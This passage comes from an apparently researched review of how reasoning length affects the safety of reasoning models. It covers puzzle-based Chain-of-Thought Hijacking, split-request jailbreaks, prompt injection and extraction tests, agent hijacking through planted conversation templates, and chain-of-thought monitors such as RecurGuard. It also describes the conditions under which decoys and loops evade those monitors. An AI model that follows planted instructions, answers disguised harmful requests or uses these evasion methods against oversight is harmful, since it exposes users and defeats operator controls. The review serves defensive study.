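Removing the refusal direction or the attention heads shows that the model uses them to refuse, but not that a long puzzle disables them. The comparison with random heads used only 1,000 tokens of reasoning, so it tested the effect of removing heads rather than of lengthening the reasoning. A more direct test would give the model a long puzzle, raise R to its short-puzzle level, and check whether the model refuses again. If it still complied, the fall in R couldn't be the main cause of its compliance.

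The researchers also removed the model's reasoning about the harmful request before measuring R, leaving only its earlier reasoning about the puzzle. A low R at that point may only reflect the puzzle, and the signal could return once the model reasons about the request.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a recovery of this kind in four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They compared activations from chains of thought that led to refusals with those from chains that led to compliance. The two groups differed clearly at the first token of the chain, less in the middle, and clearly again at the end. A weak signal in the middle of a chain therefore isn't enough to explain an unsafe answer. But their prompts weren't padded with puzzles, so the attack might still prevent the recovery.

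*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a sudden loss of the refusal signal instead of a gradual one. Models with poor safety records kept a strong signal through most of their reasoning and lost it in the last few tokens before the answer. Gradual dilution by thousands of harmless tokens wouldn't produce such a sharp fall. Better-aligned models, including a thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

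The attention result is also hard to interpret. The ratio fell by only 17%, and a model solving a puzzle should pay attention to the puzzle. Most of the reasoning in the test of R was also much longer than in the actual attacks, where the researchers limited responses to 8,000 tokens when they could. They repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and found the same trend, but weaker.

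A single direction may not capture how reasoning models refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models and found that removing refusal directions increased compliance less reliably than in models that don't reason. Removing them also damaged the models' general abilities. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) manipulated the activations of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). This reversed refusals in 39% of cases when they kept the model's original chain of thought and in 70% when they removed it. The chain had apparently been reinforcing the refusal.

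These results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence of the chain of thought can determine whether the model refuses. A chain that opens with a Sudoku may never include the sentence that would have led to a refusal, in which case a short puzzle might weaken refusals as much as a long one.

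### Long reasoning or a disguised request

A competing explanation is that the model fails to apply its rules to a disguised request, however long it reasons. Zhao and colleagues published an example attack on GPT-5 in which the prompt restates the harmful goal in neutral workplace language and makes it part of the puzzle. The model answers in the same neutral language. A model could miss the harm in such a request after very little reasoning, much as o1 answered some harmful requests that attackers had put in the past tense. The automated search may also favor good disguises, because it looks for prompts that the target doesn't refuse.

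The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which tested 15 models on harmful requests split into fragments. No fragment stated the whole request, and the final question only asked the model to combine the information. In some tests, the researchers scattered the fragments through as many as 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books. For comparison, they also inserted the request whole. The table gives the share of safe responses. The figures for fragments average three ways of splitting the request.

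| Model | Complete request, no added text | Complete request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no added text | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Splitting the request lowered the average by 45 percentage points without any added text. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by 5 points for complete requests and 13 points for split ones. Disguising the request by splitting it therefore had a larger effect than adding text. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since added text alone caused it to answer almost half of the complete requests unsafely.

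The models could usually reconstruct requests from the fragments. When the researchers split up harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them. The model apparently interpreted the combined request correctly but often didn't treat it as something to refuse.

This experiment varied the length of the input rather than the reasoning. More reasoning had the opposite effect from longer input. With fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased safe responses from 12% to 63%. With 16,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-20b failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The extra reasoning here went toward working out the user's request, whereas Chain-of-Thought Hijacking directs it to a puzzle.

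Ri and colleagues' results also suggest that refusal depends largely on the prompt. From the activation at the first token of the chain, they could predict whether a model would refuse with 76% to 88% accuracy, weighting refusals and compliance equally. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the chain, even when they forced the model to reason past its natural stopping point. If the same is true under attack, the prompt largely determines the outcome before the model has done much of the puzzle.

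Disguise is probably only part of the explanation. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that adding long, harmless text to harmful requests made several models more likely to comply, and that the position of the request in that text mattered.

### A length-matched control

Researchers could separate the effect of reasoning length from the effect of disguise by testing plain and disguised requests, each with short and long reasoning about a puzzle. The table uses invented success rates to show what each explanation predicts if it were the only cause.

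| Request and reasoning | If only length matters | If only disguise matters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, short reasoning | 5% | 5% |
| Plain request, long reasoning | 90% | 5% |
| Disguised request, short reasoning | 5% | 90% |
| Disguised request, long reasoning | 90% | 90% |

The published attack combines a disguised request with long reasoning. Both explanations predict that it will succeed, so its high success rate doesn't favor either one. If both factors matter, the two middle rows would show how much each contributes.

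The researchers would also have to keep the rest of the prompt the same. Longer reasoning puts more distance between the request and the answer, so an apparent effect of length could be an effect of position. They could test this by moving the request while keeping the total length fixed. They would also need to test the instruction to give a final answer separately. Chen and colleagues found that some models start answering when the text before the answer looks like finished reasoning, so this instruction might cut short the model's consideration of the request. The experiments on Chain-of-Thought Hijacking don't separate these factors.

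A length-matched control would also replace the puzzle reasoning with the same number of tokens on another subject. If the attack's success rate stayed the same, the puzzle's content wouldn't matter. If the rate fell sharply, length alone couldn't explain it.

*Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) includes a control of this type for a different attack, in which planted reasoning makes a model misclassify spam. The planted reasoning succeeded more than 90% of the time, even with its stated conclusions removed. Irrelevant text succeeded only about 30% of the time, even at double the length. Content therefore mattered more than length in that attack. But the longest text had only 402 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of several thousand tokens of reasoning.

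Disguise probably accounts for much of the success of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, and length may contribute in some models. This is a guess from related experiments, because nobody seems to have run the four-way comparison on this attack.

### Why a cost limit may not help

A provider can limit the damage from a slowdown attack by limiting tokens, because the extra tokens are the harm. In Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, the harm is the unsafe answer, and an attacker may be happy to pay for the reasoning needed to get it. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 8,000 tokens cost 32 cents. Charging by the token or counting tokens toward a quota would hardly discourage the attacker.

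A cap on output would have to be quite low to stop the attack. The attack succeeded under Zhao and colleagues' usual limit of 8,000 tokens, and a lower cap would cut off many answers to competition mathematics problems.

Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the refusal signal during reasoning and keeping the model's attention on harmful parts of the prompt. Nolan reported that early tests of such a defense had restored safety, but Zhao and colleagues propose it as future work. The defense would also depend on the refusal signal reliably predicting the model's behavior, which the evidence on dilution doesn't establish.

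Whether shorter reasoning would make a model safer also depends on why the attack works. If harmless reasoning dilutes the refusal signal, a lower reasoning budget should help. But if the model fails to recognize a disguised harmful request, a lower budget could make it less safe by leaving it less reasoning to detect the harm.

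## Tests of longer reasoning as a defense in other models

OpenAI's evidence for longer reasoning as a defense came from two of its own models. Open-weight models allow a stricter test because researchers can set the length of the chain of thought. In such tests, longer reasoning helped models follow explicit rules about untrusted text but barely changed how often they refused harmful requests. In several comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off, attacks succeeded more often with thinking on. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments varied different things and counted different outcomes as failures.

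### Budget forcing in twelve open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Tong Wu and six colleagues tested 12 reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens and enforced them with budget forcing. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought and prompts for a final answer. If the model tries to stop early, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait" so the model continues.

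A difficult attack can't lengthen the reasoning here, as it can in some of OpenAI's charts, so a difference in results between budgets probably comes from the budget itself. But both ends of the range are artificial. A model cut off after 100 tokens may have done little more than restate the task, and a model pushed to 16,000 may have reached its conclusion long before that.

The researchers ran three tests:

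- **Prompt injection.** They used 500 prompts that each contained a task, some text to work on, and an unrelated instruction planted in that text. One prompt asked for an explanation of a financial law, and the planted instruction asked what books are made of. The model passed if it ignored the planted question.
- **Prompt extraction.** The developer's instructions contained a secret password, and the user tried to get the model to reveal it. There were 570 of these attempts.
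- **Harmful requests.** The model received 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, without any jailbreak, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it refused.

QwQ-32B ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction rose from about 60% to 80%. Most of the other models also improved on these two tests. On harmful requests, the number of reasoning tokens made almost no difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every setting.

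These results extend OpenAI's findings to much smaller models, but they don't show a strong defense. QwQ-32B still followed about one in four planted instructions at the largest budget, even though the instructions were neither disguised nor written to persuade the model.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't help with harmful requests because such requests are ambiguous, which is also how OpenAI explained its results on past-tense requests. Differences between the prompts may also explain the result. Wu's team added explicit rules to the prompt in the prompt injection and extraction tests, such as an instruction to ignore any commands in the text, but sent the harmful requests without any. A longer chain may help mainly when the prompt contains a rule the model can return to and apply. Researchers could test this by adding a written policy to the harmful requests and checking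 whether the reasoning budget then makes a difference.

The flat result also fits Ri and colleagues' finding that refusals rarely changed after the first 20% of the chain. If the outcome is largely settled by then, another 10,000 tokens will have little effect.

### When the chain of thought counts as output

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the chain of thought instead of the final answer. They counted a failure whenever the chain contained the harmful material, such as the password or the answer to the planted question. For R1-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

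Part of this decline follows from the way they measured it. A longer chain contains everything in the shorter one plus more text, so it has more chances to include something forbidden. Suppose each token has the same probability p of being bad, regardless of the tokens before it. One token is safe with probability 1 − p, two tokens are both safe with probability (1 − p)², and L tokens are all safe with probability (1 − p)^L. The probability of at least one bad token is therefore

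1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 0.0001, a chain of 100 tokens contains a bad token about 1% of the time, and a chain of 16,000 tokens contains one about 80% of the time.

Wu and colleagues use this formula as a lower bound, which holds if the risk is at least p at every position. In real chains, the risk probably varies. A model seems most likely to repeat a password near the beginning, while it is restating its instructions. If the risk per token is 0.0001 for the first 1,000 tokens and zero afterward, the total risk levels off at about 10% however long the chain becomes. The risk could also rise later if one mention of the password makes another more likely. Without an assumption about the risk at each position, we can say only that extending a chain never removes a bad token it already contains.

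A bad token in the reasoning chain does harm only if someone can read it or a tool acts on it. If the model noted in its chain that the answer to the planted question is "paper", then ignored the question and explained the financial law as the user asked, it would fail the test on its chain but pass the test on its answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who plant instructions usually care only about the final output.

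The other two tests are more worrying for services that display the reasoning. If a password appears in the reasoning, it has leaked, even if the model refuses to reveal it in its final answer. The reasoning can also include dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out.

Hiding the reasoning chain greatly reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Although this success rate is low, a single extraction can be enough to reveal a password.

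Tools create a risk even when nobody reads the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues told some models that they could call outside services while reasoning, then planted instructions to make a particular call. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided the unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87%. However, with only 100 tokens, the model may have run out of room before it could write a call, so the perfect score doesn't necessarily show that it recognized the attack. The models also had no built-in ability to use tools while reasoning. The researchers simulated it through the prompt, so a real agent might respond differently.

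### The RICH hypothesis

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, Tavish McDonald and colleagues report that OpenAI's defense did poorly on altered images, which still fooled o1 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. To explain this, they propose the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", or RICH, which is that extra computation protects a model more when its training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. The hypothesis implies that extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already somewhat robust.

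In one example, the researchers had three vision models describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label using only the description.

| Adversarial training of the vision model | Description | Claude's label, less reasoning | Claude's label, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | an abstract picture of a person swimming | seashore | seashore |
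| Light | a black duck in the water | drake | drake |
| Heavy | a black bird, possibly a duck | redshank | American coot |

More reasoning produced the right label only when the description was accurate enough. This result comes from a single image, but the mechanism is plausible. If the attack has already destroyed the relevant information, reasoning longer about an inaccurate description is unlikely to help.

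McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with different amounts of adversarial training. A white-box attacker used projected gradient descent, which DeepSloth also used, to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a soccer ball a cube. To increase the model's computation, the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt, repeated it up to five times, and told the model to trust the text over the image. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed without the description and with five copies of it.

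| Adversarial training | Changes of up to 16 brightness levels | Changes of up to 64 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 / 7.0 | 6.2 / 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 / 27.2 | 6.7 / 9.2 |
| Heavy | No success within 100 steps | 25.4 / 63.2 |

With the larger changes, the five copies multiplied the attacker's work by 2.5 for the heavily trained model and by 1.2 for the untrained one. The lightly trained model gained more when the attacker was limited to small changes, which were closer to those in its training. This fits the hypothesis, but each average comes from only 12 tests, and the lightly trained model's averages for small changes have standard errors of about seven steps.

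Repeating a sentence is a poor substitute for reasoning, especially when the sentence contains the correct answer. A second experiment used an actual chain of thought. The models chose a label from a list of 30 for each of 200 photographs from the same set of altered images that OpenAI used. They either answered immediately or described the image first. The table gives accuracy without and with this chain of thought.

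| Adversarial training | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% |

A chain of thought helped all three models on unaltered images. On altered images, the benefit fell by about half for the untrained model, from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but didn't shrink for the trained models. McDonald and colleagues report that the gains on altered images were statistically significant for the trained models but not for the untrained one. But with 200 images, the lightly trained model's gain of 9.5 points is only six images more than the untrained model's, so this isn't strong evidence that the lightly trained model benefited more.

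Larger models without adversarial training didn't do better. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible labels, a chain of thought raised the accuracy of the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision from 27.0% to 27.5% on altered images and from 63.5% to 68.5% on unaltered ones.

McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a vision model built on gpt-oss-20b. It can reason for thousands of tokens, so OpenAI's kind of defense should suit it. Under budget forcing, longer reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Even then, some trained versions gained little. They suggest that adversarial training had already produced most of the possible improvement in those versions. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis can then account for both large and small gains in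 a robust model after the fact.

Almost all the evidence for the hypothesis comes from images. The hypothesis would also fit OpenAI's experiments with soft tokens, where reasoning helped only when the researchers limited the size of the vectors. For ordinary text, it is less clear what counts as close to the training data. A planted instruction in fluent English is familiar text to any model, and the difficulty is recognizing that it came from the wrong person.

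### Jailbreaks with thinking on and off

Some models let users turn thinking on or off, so researchers can test the same attack in both modes. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) tested four known jailbreaks this way and found that they usually succeeded more often with thinking on. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench for three such models, with thinking off and then on.

| Jailbreak | Qwen3-8B | Qwen-Plus | Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash |
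|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 13.0% / 26.0% | 5.0% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 0.8% |
| Example of a harmful answer | 2.0% / 7.5% | 0.0% / 3.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Readable prompt from a genetic algorithm | 22.8% / 40.2% | 32.5% / 36.7% | 11.7% / 18.3% |
| Forged conversation marker | 11.5% / 17.5% | 6.3% / 17.9% | 14.3% / 7.1% |

Yang also tested three smaller Qwen3 models and repeated everything on AdvBench, which makes 48 comparisons on models whose thinking can be switched on or off. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 41 comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in three. The genetic algorithm's results for the four Qwen3 models are nearly identical on the two collections, so one set may be a copying error, but the pattern doesn't depend on those results.

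The largest differences in the study are less informative because they compare different models. For example, the optimized suffixes succeeded on AdvBench 0.2% of the time against Meta's Llama 3 8B and 39.0% of the time against a Llama model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. That training could have weakened the model's refusals whether or not it reasoned before answering.

The scoring may also have favored the non-thinking mode. A response counted as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful. The sample harmful response in the judges' instructions included a chain of thought, so they may have scored the reasoning as well as the answer. If they did, the thinking mode gave them more text that could contain something harmful. Wu and colleagues, who scored only the answer in their main test, found that refusals stayed about the same as the reasoning budget grew.

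Yang reports that about 80% of the harmful responses contained phrases associated with refusal, and concludes that the models knew the requests were harmful but answered anyway. This is weak evidence because the phrases include "never", "is not" and "must", which appear in all kinds of writing.

Yang also tested changing the content of the reasoning by adding a sentence at the start of the chain of thought that committed the model to checking the request for harm. On AdvBench, this reduced the genetic algorithm's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 40.2% to zero with thinking still on, but the rate against the smallest Qwen3 model stayed at 97%. A search found explicit safety checks in 69% of the Qwen3 models' chains with the added sentence and in none without it.

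The search looked for phrases much like the added sentence, so it probably missed other kinds of safety reasoning. Yang also didn't report whether the sentence made the models refuse harmless requests. Still, the results suggest that Qwen3-8B could use its reasoning to resist the attacks but usually used it to answer the request.

### Agents that carry out planted tasks

Thinking also made an agent easier to hijack. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, tested Alibaba's Qwen-Flash on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. They planted ordinary instructions in the data the agent read, then tried three attacks that made the planted text look like part of the conversation. The table gives attack success rates with thinking off and then on.

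| Planted text | Office | Travel | Messaging | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 12% / 16% | 27% / 44% | 47% / 71% | 33% / 66% |
| Standard conversation format | 40% / 53% | 77% / 86% | 90% / 85% | 58% / 80% |
| Simulated conversation | 28% / 33% | 29% / 69% | 24% / 82% | 42% / 81% |
| Optimized conversation format | 56% / 68% | 87% / 99% | 100% / 96% | 76% / 92% |

Attacks succeeded more often with thinking in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in the messaging tasks, where attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time without thinking. The percentages are consistent with 105 cases per comparison, so the success count fell by six cases in one exception and four in the other.

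Deng and colleagues conclude that thinking made the agent better at carrying out complex planted tasks but not at recognizing them as attacks. An attack succeeds in this test only if the agent completes the attacker's task, which may take several steps. Without thinking, Qwen-Flash may have accepted some planted instructions but failed to complete them, and the test would count those failures as resistance.

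Suppose an agent with thinking off accepts 60% of planted tasks and completes half of those, so attacks succeed 30% of the time. With thinking on, it accepts only 50% but completes 90% of those, so attacks succeed 45% of the time. Thinking has made this agent more dangerous overall, even though it rejects more attacks. Deng and colleagues don't report how often their agent attempted a planted task without completing it, so their results can't distinguish this case from one where thinking also makes the agent more trusting.

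Ability probably mattered less in OpenAI's web-page test, where the attacker wanted the model to output a particular word. Any model can do that, so more reasoning could affect the result mainly by helping the model recognize that it shouldn't.

### Models that screen prompts for attacks

A model can also screen prompts for attacks before they reach another model. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested such filters for the Singapore government, which uses one to protect its public chatbots. They used 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks generated by an automated attacker.

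The filters were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect filter scores 1. GPT-5.1, the best single model, scored 0.871 with thinking off. Its precision was 97.7% and its recall 78.6%, which corresponds to catching 125 of the 159 attacks with three false alarms.

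Turning thinking on lowered the F1 score of every model that Le and colleagues compared. They gave the Gemini and Claude models a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens and set the GPT models to low effort, so these results don't show what a large budget would do.

Even in the "off" setting, each model had to reason in its visible output by classifying the prompt, estimating its potential harm and criticizing its own draft verdict before giving a final one. The test therefore compared structured reasoning alone with the same structured reasoning preceded by free-form thinking. Le and colleagues found that their structured format worked better than one that asked for a verdict more directly, which suggests that the right kind of reasoning helps with detection. The additional thinking may have been redundant, or it may have given the models more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

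### Why a thinking switch isn't a small budget

A model with a thinking switch has learned two ways of responding. Turning thinking on changes which one it uses, while raising the reasoning budget extends the one already in use. Developers may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests more thoroughly in one mode than in the other, so a chart of reasoning budgets can mislead if it shows "thinking off" as a budget of zero.

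For example, a jailbreak might succeed 5% of the time with thinking off, 25% with a short chain of thought and 12% with a long one. Someone who compared thinking on and off would correctly report that thinking makes the model less safe, while someone who compared only the two chain lengths would correctly report that more thinking makes it safer. For safety, an operator choosing between no thinking and a long chain should prefer no thinking in this example, but an operator whose model always reasons should prefer the long chain.

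The numbers are invented, but they match the direction of the results for several of these models. Yang found Qwen3 models more vulnerable with thinking on. Wu and colleagues, whose tests included some of the same models, found that larger budgets didn't weaken refusals and generally made prompt injections less successful. The two studies used different attacks and scoring, so they don't establish that any one model follows this curve. A better test would be to run the same attacks on one model with thinking off and at several budgets, and score only the answers.

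For users of commercial models that always reason, the evidence on effort levels is more relevant.

### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement arises because reasoning improves a model's performance at whatever task it is carrying out. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule in its prompt, but it can also help the model finish an attacker's task that it has already mistaken for the user's.

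Sometimes a model has to piece a request together before it can recognize the danger. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested this with split requests. When no text was added, 72% of responses were safe at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At low effort, the models did worst on the requests that took the most deduction to piece together, and more reasoning helped most on these requests. The researchers suggest that at low effort, reconstructing the request and judging whether it is harmful compete for the same limited reasoning.

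Training affects how a model uses the extra tokens. A larger budget gives gpt-oss more opportunity to consider its safety rules, while the Qwen3 models in Yang's tests rarely made explicit safety checks unless prompted. But attackers can also target safety reasoning, and a larger budget is of limited use if they can determine what the model reasons about. Chen and colleagues tested attacks that bypass or imitate safety reasoning and found that gpt-oss was about equally vulnerable at low, medium and high effort. Their two strongest attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level. GPT-5-mini's effort setting also made little difference in the tests in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*.

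How well longer reasoning defends a model also depends on the attacker's access. It looked most effective against Wu and colleagues' prompt injections, which were fixed texts that didn't adapt to the model. When the attacker in McDonald and colleagues' tests could calculate each change from the model's internal values, extra computation raised the number of steps needed from about 25 to 63 in the best case, which is still a short search. An attacker who can read the chain of thought may succeed without compromising the final answer.

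## Monitors and token limits against manipulated reasoning

If manipulated text reaches a model, an operator can still limit how long the model reasons, or stop it when the reasoning goes wrong. Some controls check the input before the model runs. Others count the tokens in the chain of thought, examine its content, or add up the tokens an account uses in a day. A control that prevents one problem may cause another. For example, a token limit caps the bill but may leave the user without an answer.

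RecurGuard is a program that reads a chain of thought as the model writes it and stops the model when the reasoning gets stuck on a decoy task. In *RecurGuard*, Aziz and Kibria (2026) tested the program against OverThink's planted puzzles and ExtendAttack's encoded characters.

### How RecurGuard detects a decoy

RecurGuard splits the chain of thought into chunks of 64 words. A small language model converts each chunk, and the user's question, into a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. RecurGuard can then score the similarity of any two texts. The score is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It calculates three signals for each new chunk:

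- Recurrence rate is the share of the previous 20 chunks whose similarity to the new one is above 0.70. A rate above 20% is suspicious.
- Volume growth is the change in the average distance between recent chunks when the new chunk joins them. A change below 0.01 is suspicious, because it means that the reasoning covers little new ground.
- Task progress is the new chunk's similarity to the question minus its highest similarity to any earlier chunk. A value below −0.738 is suspicious.

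RecurGuard stops the model when all three signals are suspicious for three chunks in a row. It ignores the first two chunks, so it can't act before the model has written 320 words.

Suppose a user asks about Mars, and the retrieved page contains a Sudoku. A chunk of Sudoku reasoning might have a similarity of 0.05 to the question and 0.85 to an earlier Sudoku chunk, so its task progress is −0.80, which is suspicious. A chunk about Mars might score 0.60 and 0.65, for a task progress of −0.05. The comparison with earlier chunks helps when a user asks for a summary, because a correct summary may have little in common with the words "summarize this article", but each part of it usually covers something new.

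### Detection, false alarms and savings

Aziz and Kibria ran their main tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table compares RecurGuard with two simpler alarms. The length alarm flags responses longer than 99% of the clean responses used to set its threshold. The similarity alarm flags final answers that have too little in common with the question. The last two attacks in the table are decoys that Aziz and Kibria designed to evade detection.

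| | RecurGuard | Length alarm | Similarity alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink detected | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| ExtendAttack detected | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Puzzle on the user's topic detected | 21% | 94% | 38% |
| Filler close to the user's task detected | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| False alarms, factual questions | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms, programming | 1% | 69% | 1% |
| False alarms, school mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% |
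| False alarms, summaries | 0% | 0% | 89% |

RecurGuard's advantage is its low false-alarm rate, since the length alarm caught more attacks of every kind. But the comparison is unfair to the length alarm, because Aziz and Kibria set its threshold on short factual questions and RecurGuard's thresholds on a mixture that included programming, mathematics and summaries. A length alarm with a separate threshold for each kind of task would surely flag far fewer than 69% of ordinary programs.

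Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 programming requests contain a decoy, RecurGuard would stop about 99 of those and about 1,000 legitimate requests.

Almost all of RecurGuard's performance comes from one of its three signals, task progress. That signal alone detected 99% of OverThink attacks with no false alarms on factual questions, the same result as all three together. The other two, recurrence rate and volume growth, each caught every attack but had false-alarm rates of about 5%.

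RecurGuard saved about 92% of the output tokens when it stopped a detected OverThink attack. The attacked responses averaged 8,155 tokens, so RecurGuard stopped them after roughly 650. Normal responses averaged 357 tokens, so the slowdown factor fell from 22.8 to about 1.8. But the user still has no answer, and if the operator runs the request again with the same page, the model will probably start on the same puzzle.

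RecurGuard also needs access to the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns only a summary of its chain of thought, and RecurGuard detected 5 of 30 OverThink attacks on it. The similarity alarm caught all 30, but it checks the finished answer, so it can't save any tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no reasoning in the three requests that Aziz and Kibria tried, so RecurGuard had nothing to analyze. RecurGuard is therefore mainly useful to operators who run open-weight models. Anthropic or OpenAI could run a similar monitor on their own servers, where the full chain of thought is available.

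### Attackers who know about the monitor

An attacker can evade RecurGuard by keeping the decoy close to the user's question. Aziz and Kibria tested this with a puzzle that used words from the question's topic. It made responses 11.9 times as long, and both RecurGuard and the similarity alarm missed it about half the time. RecurGuard's signals were often suspicious for a chunk or two but not for three in a row.

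Filler that stayed close to the user's task evaded both monitors in all 100 tests. But it made responses only 2.2 times as long, apparently because reasoning close to the question led the model to an answer. Aziz and Kibria conclude that an attacker has to give up most of the slowdown to avoid detection completely. Their supporting theorem only restates the definition of task progress, by which a chunk escapes the alarm if its similarity to the question is no more than 0.738 below its highest similarity to any earlier chunk.

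This condition is easy to meet. Similarity can't exceed 1, so a chunk with a similarity above 0.262 to the question can't trigger the alarm, however repetitive the reasoning is. A chunk unrelated to the question also avoids the alarm if its similarity to every earlier chunk is at most 0.738. In principle, a long and varied decoy could meet this condition without staying on the user's topic. Aziz and Kibria tried two varied decoys, which made responses at most 1.5 times as long, but they ran only three tests of each. They wrote all the evasive decoys by hand, and an automated search like those used in OverThink and ReasoningBomb might find better ones.

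The same condition suggests that RecurGuard would miss puzzles that users submit themselves, such as ReasoningBomb's, because the puzzle is then the user's question and reasoning about it counts as progress. Aziz and Kibria didn't test this case.

### A second model that checks each step

A language model can check another model's reasoning for more kinds of error than RecurGuard's similarity scores can detect. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each reasoning step along with the question and all earlier steps. It looks for nine kinds of error, including looping, drifting from the goal, and reaching a conclusion without the reasoning to support it, and stops the model if it finds one.

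On a set of faulty chains, Gemini 3 Flash found the start of a loop 2% of the time without the list of errors and 94% of the time with it. For unsupported conclusions, the list raised the rate from 44% to 92%. With the list, Gemini raised false alarms on only two of 193 correct chains (1.04%).

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor in their tests against live attacks. OverThink's slowdown factor fell from 3.39 to 0.67 on a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and from 29.74 to 0.26 on Phi-4-mini-reasoning. A factor below 1 means the monitor stopped the model before it had done its normal amount of reasoning, so these results are less of a success than they seem. Wang and colleagues didn't report GPT-4o's false-alarm rate, and Gemini's low rate doesn't show how often GPT-4o would stop legitimate requests.

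The monitor also worked against misdirected reasoning. In one attack, a wrong answer placed in the prompt led DeepSeek-V3.2 to give a wrong final answer 30% of the time, and the monitor reduced this to 3%. In another, which used corrupted worked examples, the monitor reduced the success rate from 78% to zero. These rates count only wrong answers, so a stopped request counts as a success for the defense even though the user gets no answer.

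The slowdown factors exclude the monitor's computation, which can be large. For a chain of 20 steps with 100 tokens each, the monitor reads 100 tokens at the first step, 200 at the second and 2,000 at the last. It reads 21,000 tokens in total to check a chain of 2,000. Reading a token takes less computation than writing one, and a provider can store some of the work between steps, but a second large model still has to run alongside the first on every request.

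An attacker may also be able to exploit how the monitor divides the chain into steps, since it treats each blank line as the end of a step. In one test, the model repeated itself without any blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. The response took 50 seconds with the monitor and 42 without it. Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the monitor resists attackers who adapt to it, but they later acknowledge that this needs further study, and they did not test it against such an attacker.

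### Correcting the reasoning instead of stopping it

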